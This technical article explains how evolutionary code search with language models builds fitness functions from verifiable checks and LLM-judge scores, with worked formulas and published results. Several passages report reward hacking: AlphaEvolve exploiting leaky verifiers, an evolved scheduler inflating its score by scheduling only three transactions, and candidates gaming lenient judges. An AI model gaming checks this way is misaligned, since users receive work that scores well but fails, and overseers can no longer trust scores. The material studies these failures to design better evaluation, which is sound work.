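# Combining verifiable checks and learned scores in fitness functions for evolutionary search

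## How evolutionary search with language models uses a fitness function

Evolutionary search solves a problem by keeping a population of possible solutions, making altered copies of the better ones, measuring the copies and repeating the process. Programmers have long applied this method to code, as genetic programming, but they had to design the permitted alterations by hand for each problem. Large language models (LLMs) can now take over that step. Because they have trained on vast amounts of code, the edits they propose make more sense than random ones.

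A *candidate* is a program, prompt or agent design that the search produces. An agent is a language model together with the instructions and tools it needs to carry out a task over several steps. The *fitness function* turns a candidate's evaluation results into the signal the search uses to choose which candidates to keep and breed from. Only the fitness function and whatever the user writes in the prompt represent what the user wants. If the fitness function leaves out a property, selection will not preserve it.

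### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, runs the cycle in what is now its usual form. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, gives the loop in six lines of pseudocode. The system first draws a parent program from the *archive*, the store of past candidates, along with a few other programs as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's notes on the problem. An LLM responds with edits, each of which pairs a stretch of the existing code with its replacement. The system applies the edits to the parent to produce a child program, which an evaluator runs and scores. The system then adds the child and its results to the archive, and may draw it as a parent in a later cycle.

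Evaluation results affect the search in two ways. They influence which candidates become parents, and they appear in the prompt, so the LLM can read how well earlier programs did before it writes the next one. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator returns error logs as well as scores for use in the prompt. A crash report can help the LLM repair a program even though it doesn't increase the program's fitness.

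In the first route, parent selection, the fitness function affects how likely each candidate is to be chosen as a parent. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and separates the evaluation function from the fitness function, which other writers often merge. The evaluation function *h* maps a candidate to a list of measurements, such as running time, memory use and the value of the objective. The fitness function maps the candidate to a single non-negative number, typically the main measurement on that list. A program that fails to run gets a fitness of zero. To refine a good program, CodeEvolve sorts the population by fitness and draws a parent with probability proportional to 1/rank. With three candidates, the probabilities are 6/11 for the best, 3/11 for the second and 2/11 for the last. On exploratory turns, CodeEvolve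 draws parents uniformly at random, regardless of fitness.

The measurements come from two sources. A *verifiable check* is a test that code carries out by a fixed rule, such as a unit test, a constraint, or a measured running time. It may return a yes or no, or a quantity. A *learned score* is a trained model's numerical estimate of quality. The model can be a small predictor fitted to past human choices, or a language model prompted to grade the candidate, usually called an *LLM judge*. Both sources can mislead. A verifiable check follows its rule, but the rule may cover less than the user cares about. A learned score can also misjudge the quality it is meant to measure, in ways that nobody wrote down.

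### FunSearch and the purely programmatic case

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which used no language models in evaluation. The user supplies an `evaluate` function and a first program, which can be trivial. One test case was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3.

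FunSearch evolved only a small part of the program for this problem: a function, written by the LLM, that assigned a priority to each vector. A fixed skeleton started from an empty set and repeatedly added the highest-priority vector that did not break the rule. The score was the size of the finished set. The LLM did not have to be trusted, because the skeleton enforced the rule whatever the priorities were, and the size was a simple count. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs reached that size.

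Programs that overran their time or memory limits, or produced invalid output, never entered the archive. That is the simplest form of a *gate*, a condition a candidate must meet before any other score counts. For the programs that passed, FunSearch combined the scores on the different inputs into one number, for instance by taking the mean. It then grouped programs with identical scores on every input into clusters, and drew a cluster *i* with score *s_i* with probability

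P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

The temperature *T* sets how strict the selection is. A cluster whose score exceeds another's by exactly *T* is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the parent. FunSearch lowered *T* steadily as programs accumulated and then reset it, so selection repeatedly grew stricter and then loosened. CodeEvolve's ranking rule uses only the order of the candidates, but the FunSearch formula also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so a single cluster with an inflated score can supply a large share of the parents.

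Within a cluster, FunSearch favoured shorter programs, measured in characters. Programs in a cluster had the same score on every input, so length acted as a *tie-breaker*, a score with so little weight that it only orders candidates equal on the main score. Length is a crude measure of simplicity, but code can compute it.

A second test case, online bin packing, shows that a purely programmatic score can be enough to evolve a program that outperforms a common rule. The program had to place each item in a bin as it arrived, without knowing which items would follow. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved it on instances they had generated, then tested it on four standard datasets after the search ended. The evolved rule used between 2.47% and 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound. "Best fit", a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that can still take it, used between 4.94%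 and 6.06% more than the same bound. The standard datasets served as a *held-out check*, a verifiable check whose results never reach the search, so the gain cannot come from tuning the program to those instances.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when evaluation is efficient and the score reflects partial improvement. They put generating mathematical proofs outside its scope because that task lacks a rich enough score. A proof checker can very reliably tell a correct proof from an incorrect one, but a search that starts from failures also needs a way to tell a nearly correct proof from nonsense.

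### AlphaEvolve and its two uses for a language model's grade

FunSearch optimised a single metric. In AlphaEvolve, the user's function *h* returns a dictionary of named numbers, and the system tries to raise them all. For many mathematical problems, *h* is still very short. For example, if the user wants the largest graph with a certain property, *h* runs the candidate to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

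The search for faster matrix multiplication needed a more elaborate evaluation. Each candidate was itself a search algorithm that looked for a way to multiply two matrices with as few scalar multiplications as possible. Novikov and colleagues ran every candidate from several random starting points and recorded, for each matrix size, the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. If two candidates both get down to 49 multiplications, the fraction shows which does so more reliably, and selection can favor that one. The evaluator also rounded the entries of each solution to whole or half numbers so that no solution could pass because of a small numerical error. One result was a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex-valued matrices with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best method of this kind had needed 49.

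Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several metrics often improved the result on a single target metric, even when that was the only one the user cared about. They suspect this is because programs that excel on different metrics tend to have different structures, and more varied examples in the prompt lead the LLM to more varied proposals. For similar reasons, AlphaEvolve's archive keeps diverse candidates as well as the top scorers.

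All of this assumes that the user can write *h*. The white paper also covers cases where the user cannot write all of it, because a good solution has some characteristic that is hard to define exactly. Its example is the simplicity of the program. FunSearch had approximated simplicity by counting characters, but a short program can be harder to follow than a longer one. AlphaEvolve therefore offers what the white paper calls LLM-generated feedback, in which LLM calls separate from those that write the code grade the property. The user can use the grade in one of two ways.

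- **Score.** The grade joins the dictionary beside the numbers that code has computed, and it steers the search as they do. A candidate can gain fitness because the judge likes it.
- **Veto.** The system discards a candidate that fails the judge's criterion. A *veto* is a gate that an LLM judge operates: it can reject a candidate but cannot raise its score.

A judge's mistakes have different effects depending on whether the search uses its output as a score or a veto. If the judge mistakes a convoluted program for a simple one, the inflated score may help that program become a parent. A veto would only let the program through, and it would still have to do well on the verifiable checks. But if the judge wrongly fails a good program, a veto removes it from the search permanently, whereas a low score would leave it some chance of surviving on its other scores.

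### What the published results rest on

Most published AlphaEvolve results rely on evaluation by programs. Novikov and colleagues focused on mathematics, computer science and the optimisation of computer systems because those fields usually allow automated metrics. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Each problem had a mathematical definition of what made one construction better than another.

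A larger follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It uses "fitness function" to mean the whole evaluator, which it describes as a deterministic piece of code. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leaves exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a grid. The score counted the tiles and added a penalty. The penalty was infinite if two tiles overlapped; otherwise it grew as the number of uncovered squares in each row and column moved further from one. A nearly valid tiling therefore scored better than one far from valid, so selection could move towards validity gradually. AlphaEvolve found the optimal construction for every grid whose side length is a perfect square, the only sizes on which the evaluator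 had tested it, but its results on other sizes were uneven. The paper also reports that AlphaEvolve exploited leaky verifiers as well as the unreliable answers of cheap LLMs, so evaluating with code did not rule out exploitation.

These results are therefore good evidence that the loop works when code can measure what the user wants, but weak evidence about LLM judges in either role.

Google's advice to its customers is stricter than the white paper. *Quantify the optimization target*, a page in Google Cloud's product documentation, says that the score must be computed by the evaluator, "never by the LLM, and never by a person". It warns that a raw LLM rubric used as the live score is slow and noisy and quickly invites gaming. Where quality is a matter of taste, the page recommends that an expert choose between pairs of outputs and that the user fit a fixed formula to those choices before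 the search begins. The formula always gives the same candidate the same score, which an LLM judge may not, but it is still a learned score and can contain errors from the fitting.

AlphaEvolve began as a research project and is now a commercial service. Google announced a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and general availability on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google supplies the language models, the archive and the component that builds the prompts. The customer writes the evaluator, runs it on hardware they choose and sends back the scores. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 candidates and using thousands for hard problems. By comparison, the FunSearch results took roughly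 one million LLM samples.

The customer cases give some idea of what goes into a working fitness function. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the online retailer Coolblue wanted to improve its demand forecasts and used a metric that combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over the full 28. The metric also strictly penalised forecasts that were too low, since the shop needs enough stock. After about 200 iterations, the forecast error had fallen by more than 5%. InfoQ notes in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* that every case in the announcement has a number to optimise, and that all the figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmark.

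Open-source systems include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Assumpção and colleagues, who developed CodeEvolve, compared it with the other systems on nine problem instances from the AlphaEvolve white paper. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported result on five, and it outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six when all three had the same budget and language models. The problems involve packing, point placement and inequalities, all of which code can score, so the results are evidence of how well each system searches but very little evidence of how it would handle an unreliable score.

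Mathematical constructions suit these systems because code can test the finished object directly. For a cap set, for example, code can count the vectors and confirm that no three of them add up to zero. Prompts and agents often produce explanations, advice or decisions whose quality no fixed rule can measure, so their fitness functions have to rely more on learned scores.

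## Why selection finds the errors in a learned score

A learned score can be right on average and still mislead a search, because the search keeps only the candidates with the highest scores. A candidate can reach the top by being good or by having a large error in its favour. The more candidates the search compares, the larger the errors it is likely to encounter.

### How much of the winner's score is real

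Suppose a candidate's learned score *S* is the sum of its true quality *Q* and an error *E*. Let *Q* and *E* be independent, with normal (bell-shaped) distributions around zero and standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore

2.51 × √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

The next step is to ask how good a candidate with a given score is likely to be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

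expected *Q* given *S* = *S* × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

Selecting for a high learned score favors both quality and error, in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from quality. If the error's standard deviation rises to 3, its variance is nine times that of quality, and only a tenth of the lead comes from quality.

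| Standard deviation of the error | Candidates compared | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect judge) | 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 0 (a perfect judge) | 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

Even the noisiest judge here does better than picking a candidate at random, which would give a quality of zero. But the winning score doesn't reveal the problem, because the noisiest judge produces the highest winning scores even though its winners have the lowest quality. Comparing a hundred times as many candidates with that judge adds 0.43 to the winner's quality and 3.8 to the error in its score.

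In this model, more selection never makes the winner worse, but the gains shrink and the score increasingly overstates them. This result depends on the errors being both normal and independent of quality.

### Rare, large errors

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the shape of the error distribution matters. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Normal distributions thin out very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. If quality and error are both normally distributed, an extreme value of either is therefore very rare, and a high sum of the two most likely comes from a moderate amount of each. A heavy-tailed distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high sum almost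 always comes from a huge error, with quality close to average.

When a judge has a rare error, searching more candidates can produce a worse winner. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points for a certain phrase, which one candidate in a hundred happens to contain. Among 10 candidates, the phrase is usually absent, and the winner's quality averages about 1.4, against 1.5 with a perfect judge. Among 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and the winner's quality averages only about 1.1, against 2.5 with a perfect judge.

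With 1,000 candidates, several contain the phrase and the judge picks the best of them, so average quality recovers to about 1.5. This happens because the error is limited in size. When errors are heavy-tailed, larger samples keep producing larger ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens to the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality falls back to the average of the whole population, so selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential curve, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound.

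They also looked at two open reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores and not their errors. A sample of tens of thousands of texts can also miss the rare ones that an intensive search would find.

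Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among middling candidates. A judge with this error has no bias to detect and scores the best candidates exactly right. But the highest scores go to middling candidates with large positive errors, so stronger selection still picks a middling candidate.

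### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Because human grades are expensive, they used a large reward model's score instead and called it the "gold" score. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then selected responses with the small models while tracking the gold score. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model generates *n* responses and the small reward model picks one.

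They expressed the amount of selection as a distance *d* between the original distribution of responses and the selected one. For best-of-*n*, *d* is the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This distance grows slowly: it is about 1.9 for 100 responses and about 3.2 for 60,000. The gain in gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

The coefficient α is the rate at which selection improves true quality at first, and β measures how quickly errors reduce that gain. True quality rises, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then declines, while the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later test with *n* up to 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

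Independent normal errors cannot produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, and selection then finds responses so long that this stops being true. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the response worse.

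The experiment is from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. It left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies this using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, the paper reports the highest gold score reached when selecting from up to 8,192 responses. The peak grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Under that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

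The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root. They distinguish √(log *M*) from log *M* much less well, and for the smallest model the tests found no difference. Either way, more training data raises the peak very slowly. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the amount of selection worth applying also grows with log *M*. For best-of-*n*, that means the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A user who fits a predictor to a few hundred expert choices and then searches through thousands of programs is likely to be searching far more candidates than is worthwhile. The law doesn't directly cover an LLM judge that works from a prompt, because that judge isn't fitted to a known number of comparisons.

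### Breeding passes the error on

Unlike best-of-*n*, which draws every candidate from the same source, an evolutionary search makes new candidates from earlier winners, so it matters whether a child inherits the error in its parent's score. Some errors are noise in the grading. An LLM judge may give the same program a 7 on one reading and an 8 on the next, and a child doesn't inherit this noise because it is graded separately. Other errors come from something in the candidate, such as a confident comment or a bug that the judge mistakes for correct behaviour, and a child that copies that text also gets the undeserved points.

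In the normal model, suppose a parent has 100 children whose quality and error differ from the parent's by separate random amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring child becomes the next parent. After ten rounds, true quality has risen by about 18 and the score by about 35. If the error were only grading noise, quality would rise by the same amount, but the final score would overstate it by less than 2.

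In a real search, improvement slows as programs get close to the best possible, because their children differ less and less in quality. But the judge's errors in scoring those children may vary as much as ever. If the standard deviation of the change in quality falls to 0.3 and that of the error stays at 1, each round adds about 0.2 to quality and 2.4 to error. A search can therefore start out mostly improving its candidates and end up mostly exploiting the judge, even if the judge and the selection rule stay the same. In systems like AlphaEvolve, these exploits can also spread through the prompt, which gives the LLM high-scoring programs as examples.

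In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks and found an exploit that had spread in this way. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, and the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run on that task, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level. The scorer was ordinary code with a missing check, so this case is evidence about inheritance and not about LLM judges in particular. But selection acts only on the score, so it would spread a judge's error in the same way.

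### A judge that scores plausibility

An LLM judge without a correct answer to compare against has to go by how right a candidate looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such judgements. In a procedure known as self-play, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Training then pushed it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer in a short format without working through the problem. A held-out check compared each final answer with the known solution.

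After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly and changed nothing else, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that the judge's grades caused the inflation rather than the training method.

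The wrong answers also got past judges that had played no part in the training. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to plausibility, so an answer that looks more plausible gets past all of them. A panel helps with errors that its members don't share, but the members of this one largely shared these errors.

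Zhou also derives that the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can inflate the rate only by accepting wrong answers. On a set of factual questions where the model was right 89% of the time, self-play produced no inflation. The risk is greatest when most candidates are wrong, as they usually are at the start of a hard search.

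Self-play changes the model that writes the answers, whereas an evolutionary search usually leaves the model alone and selects among its outputs. Another of Zhou's tests is closer to that case. A smaller Qwen model, without further training, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Zhou compared the judge's acceptance rate for its chosen programs with the share of those programs that passed hidden unit tests. The gap was 20 percentage points with one program per problem and 59 points when the judge chose the best of 16. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

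Zhou then tried two instructions intended to make the judge more careful, both with the candidate's answer in view. The first was to solve the problem before scoring, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from the trained model. The second was *commit-first judging*, in which the judge must write down its own answer before comparing, and the system accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. With this method, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. A judge that is only told to solve the problem first can still be influenced by the candidate's answer, and requiring a written answer and a fixed matching rule leaves much less room for that.

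If the candidate has no influence on the judge's answer, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. Zhou then hid the candidate until the judge had answered, and used the resulting verdict as the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

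The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Zhou's main results also come from small models and from problems whose answer is a single number, which code can match exactly. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose in three runs out of five, so this kind of training can cause inflation but does not always do so.

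### Saturation

Adding verifiable checks to the fitness function may counter errors in the learned score, but the checks can steer the search only while candidates get different results on them. *Saturation* is the state in which all surviving candidates get the same result on a check, so it no longer separates them.

Suppose fitness is a weighted sum, *F* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*J*, where *C* is the share of tests a candidate passes and *J* is the judge's score. The difference between two candidates *a* and *b* is

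*F*_a − *F*_b = *w*(*C*_a − *C*_b) + (1 − *w*)(*J*_a − *J*_b).

If both candidates pass every test, the first term is zero and the judge alone decides which ranks higher. This is true for every test weight below 1, so giving the tests 99% of the weight and the judge 1% ranks these candidates the same way as an equal split.

How the judge's weight affects the choice of parents depends on the selection rule. Under CodeEvolve's ranking rule, the weight makes no difference once the tests have saturated. Under FunSearch's formula, a smaller weight makes the preference weaker but doesn't change its direction. A learned score that the user added as a tie-breaker can therefore become the only thing the search selects for. Candidates that fail a test still lose fitness, but the tests no longer reward improvement.

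### An experiment with half tests and half judge

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a small search for solutions to four short Python tasks. Half of the fitness was the share of visible unit tests that a program passed, and half was the score from an LLM judge. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, set up according to the documentation of DeepEval, a widely used evaluation framework. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight candidates per round, and the best two were the starting point for the next round. Each run had twelve rounds and produced 96 candidates.

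A held-out test suite measured whether the programs really worked. Gozel counted a candidate as diverged if its fitness was at least 0.8 and it failed the held-out suite. A program that passes all the visible tests already has a fitness of 0.5, so it needs a judge score of only 0.6 to reach 0.8.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In the first run, 90 of the 96 candidates diverged, and in the second, 93 did. Average fitness in the last round was 0.97 in the first run and 0.96 in the second, but the programs passed only about two thirds of the held-out checks. The winning program merged intervals that didn't touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The visible test for touching intervals missed this error because it used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which a correct program also merges into (1, 3). Every candidate passed every visible test in every round, so only the judge's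 score could distinguish them.

The judge singled out the faulty condition, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. Its assessment was based on the same misreading of the task as the author's program.

The counts also show that the generator often made this mistake without selection. Only six candidates in the first run and three in the second had not diverged, so several of the first eight must have diverged before any selection took place. The judge then failed to select against the mistake. The experiment had no run with random selection for comparison, so it can't show how much breeding added to the problem.

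On another task, parsing written durations, 37 candidates diverged in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with fully correct programs. On the remaining two tasks, the generator wrote correct code from the first round, so no gap could develop.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel repeated the runs with commit-first judging. The judge solved each task once, before the search began, and the evaluation compared every candidate with that solution.

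| Task | Diverged candidates, standard judge (two runs) | Diverged candidates, commit-first judge (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

For intervals, the solution Gozel logged was correct, and the final programs passed every held-out check. For durations, the judge's program wrongly accepted malformed input and passed two thirds of the held-out checks. One of the two runs recovered almost fully. In the other, the population also ended up passing exactly two thirds of the checks, with a fitness of 0.99. The search had reproduced the judge's mistake, and the mistake was not visible in the scores.

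This result fits Zhou's bound, but the bound offers little assurance for a search on a single task. An error rate of 7% is an average over many problems. Here the judge commits to one solution, which is right or wrong for the whole run, and the search has 96 attempts to match it. Commit-first judging also suits tasks that the judge can already solve, but people mostly use evolutionary search for tasks where nobody has a good solution yet.

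Using a more capable judge did not reduce divergence. Gozel ran the interval task with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, as the standard judge. Only 4 of 96 candidates diverged, and the final programs were correct. A strict mode, which converts the large judge's score to pass or fail, did not prevent divergence.

To find out why, Gozel probed each judge's competence by asking it to solve each task three times and running its solutions against the held-out checks. The small judge solved the interval task all three times, and the large one only once. Neither solved the duration task. The probe cost about 15 pence for the large judge and 3 pence for the small one, so a user could easily run it before a search.

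The probe's results broadly match the outcomes, but three attempts are a small sample. A judge that solves a task 70% of the time would get at most one of three right in about a fifth of such probes. A result of one in three is also hard to reconcile with two perfect commit-first runs on the interval task. The judge may have committed to one of its better solutions in those runs, and a worse one could have misled the search, as it did with durations. Because a single solution sets the standard for a whole run, it makes sense to use the probe to check that solution before the search begins.

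The evidence is narrow. It comes from one author and four small tasks, only two of which left room for a gap. The main conditions were run twice, and those with the small judge and the strict mode once. The rule Gozel had set in advance for admitting tasks excluded all four, mostly because the held-out suites were too coarse. Gozel reported them anyway and called the rule a design error. Two held-out checks tested for things that weren't in the task descriptions, although removing them doesn't change the counts of diverged candidates. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the paper includes the tests and the record of every candidate, so others can recompute the scores.

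The standard judge in these runs was typical of what developers start from. Gozel examined 27 default judge configurations from eight vendors of evaluation software. Three grade subjective qualities, where there is no single answer for a judge to commit to and no held-out check that could test its competence. None of the other 24 had the judge commit to an answer, and nine of them told it to reason step by step with the candidate in view, the approach that had let through 72% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

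## Deciding what code can check and building a learned score for the rest

To build a fitness function, the user first lists everything they want from a candidate and decides which items code can compute. The rest need a learned score. Selection favors candidates that this score overrates, so it is best to leave as little to it as possible.

Suppose a courier company wants to evolve a program that plans delivery routes. It wants short routes, fast planning, few late parcels when traffic is bad, and good estimates of how long each stop takes. It also wants code that its engineers can maintain and route notes that drivers find clear. Google Cloud lists four measurement methods for AlphaEvolve, and each of the first four goals fits one of them.

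| Wish | Method | What the evaluator does | What the number can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short routes | Direct calculation | Adds up the distances in the plan | Streets where a van can't stop |
| Fast planning | Performance test | Times the program on the company's own hardware, over several runs | Days with more parcels than the test cases |
| Few late parcels | Deterministic simulation | Replays the same recorded traffic for every candidate | Traffic unlike the recordings |
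| Good time estimates | Out-of-sample validation | Fits the candidate's model to some past deliveries and scores it on others | Changes since those deliveries |

According to Google Cloud, many real deployments guide the search with a method that takes few resources and confirm the best candidates with one that takes many. The courier company could guide the search with the simulation, then test the best few programs on real vans.

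Some simulators are learned scores because they use a model fitted to past measurements instead of rules an engineer wrote by hand. Both kinds run as code and can give a candidate the same score every time, but the fitted model may be wrong about candidates unlike those in its data.

### Turning readability into a check

Maintainability has no obvious formula, but parts of it can be computed. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* suggests adding code length or complexity as a secondary metric, and says that AlphaEvolve can shrink a file by up to 50% without making it work any worse. It also warns against counting characters, because the LLM then deletes comments, which improves the score but makes the code harder to read.

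The page recommends measuring the program's structure instead. One option is to count the nodes in its *abstract syntax tree*, which a parser builds to represent the operations, variables and statements in the code. Comments don't appear in this tree, so deleting them doesn't change the count. Another option is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through the code. For a simple function, this is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with one loop and two `if` statements has a complexity of 4.

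These counts have gaps too. Renaming `total_cost` to `x` changes neither count. In Python, a docstring (a description written as a string at the top of a function) adds two nodes to the tree, so a search that minimises nodes still gains a little by deleting it. Replacing a clear chain of conditions with an obscure arithmetic formula can also lower cyclomatic complexity. Using both counts helps here, since the formula may remove branches but add nodes.

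Code still can't check whether a name describes what a variable holds, or whether a comment is true. The learned score now has to cover only those narrower questions, and a mistake in it affects less of the fitness than a mistake in one overall readability grade.

### The probability of a "yes"

One of the simplest learned scores comes from asking a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a driver would understand a set of route notes. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the evaluator can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of taking only the answer. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used the logarithms of these probabilities to score short stories and opinion pieces. One way to turn them into a number between 0 and 1 is

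score = *p*_yes / (*p*_yes + *p*_no) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log *p*_yes − log *p*_no))).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Another candidate with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.14 would score 0.825. The model would most likely answer "yes" for both candidates, so the answers alone would leave them tied. The method needs only one short call per question, but not every provider lets users see the probabilities.

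A finer score is not necessarily more accurate. In the same study, six people rated 140 generated texts, with two raters per text. Their ratings generally rose with the model's score, but this relationship disappeared among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. The paper suggests that some texts gained their scores by using phrasing the model overrated. A search makes many of its choices among high scorers, where in this case the score no longer predicted which texts people would prefer.

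### A list of requirements

A judge asked whether some route notes are good has to decide what "good" means each time. The user can instead break the quality into requirements that the judge answers with yes or no, and then average the answers. If *v*_i is 1 when the candidate meets requirement *i* and 0 when it does not, the score for *k* requirements is

score = (*v*_1 + *v*_2 + … + *v*_k) / *k*.

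The route notes might need to identify the right entrance, tell the driver where to leave a parcel, mention any access problem and be no more than three sentences long. Notes that meet three of these four requirements score 0.75. Writing the list also makes it clear that the length limit can become a verifiable check, since code can count sentences.

The average treats every requirement as equally important unless the user adds weights, and it does not measure qualities the list omits. With four requirements it can take only five values, so many candidates will tie. Once every surviving candidate meets every requirement, the score saturates, as unit tests can.

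*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MADE, an evolutionary search built around such a list. One LLM agent breaks the user's request into requirements, another writes candidates and a third judges them. The judge was GPT-4o, and on most of the tests the writer was the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The population held four candidates. In each of three rounds, the best candidate carried over unchanged, and the top two served as parents. The writer received a parent together with the judge's written criticism of it.

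One test used DevAI, a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Some requirements depend on others, since a program can't, for example, plot its results correctly if it hasn't loaded the right data. On the strict measure, which counts a requirement only if its prerequisites are also met, Zhao and colleagues report an improvement from 39.9% to 61.9%.

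The 39.9% is the score of GPT-Pilot, a different system that used an earlier version of GPT-4o. MADE's first population scored 48.5% before any evolution, so the three rounds account for 13.4 percentage points of the gain. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, or from two tasks to one. A difference of one task is too small to establish a trend, but an average rewards partial progress on many requirements as much as finishing a task.

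### Who graded MADE's results

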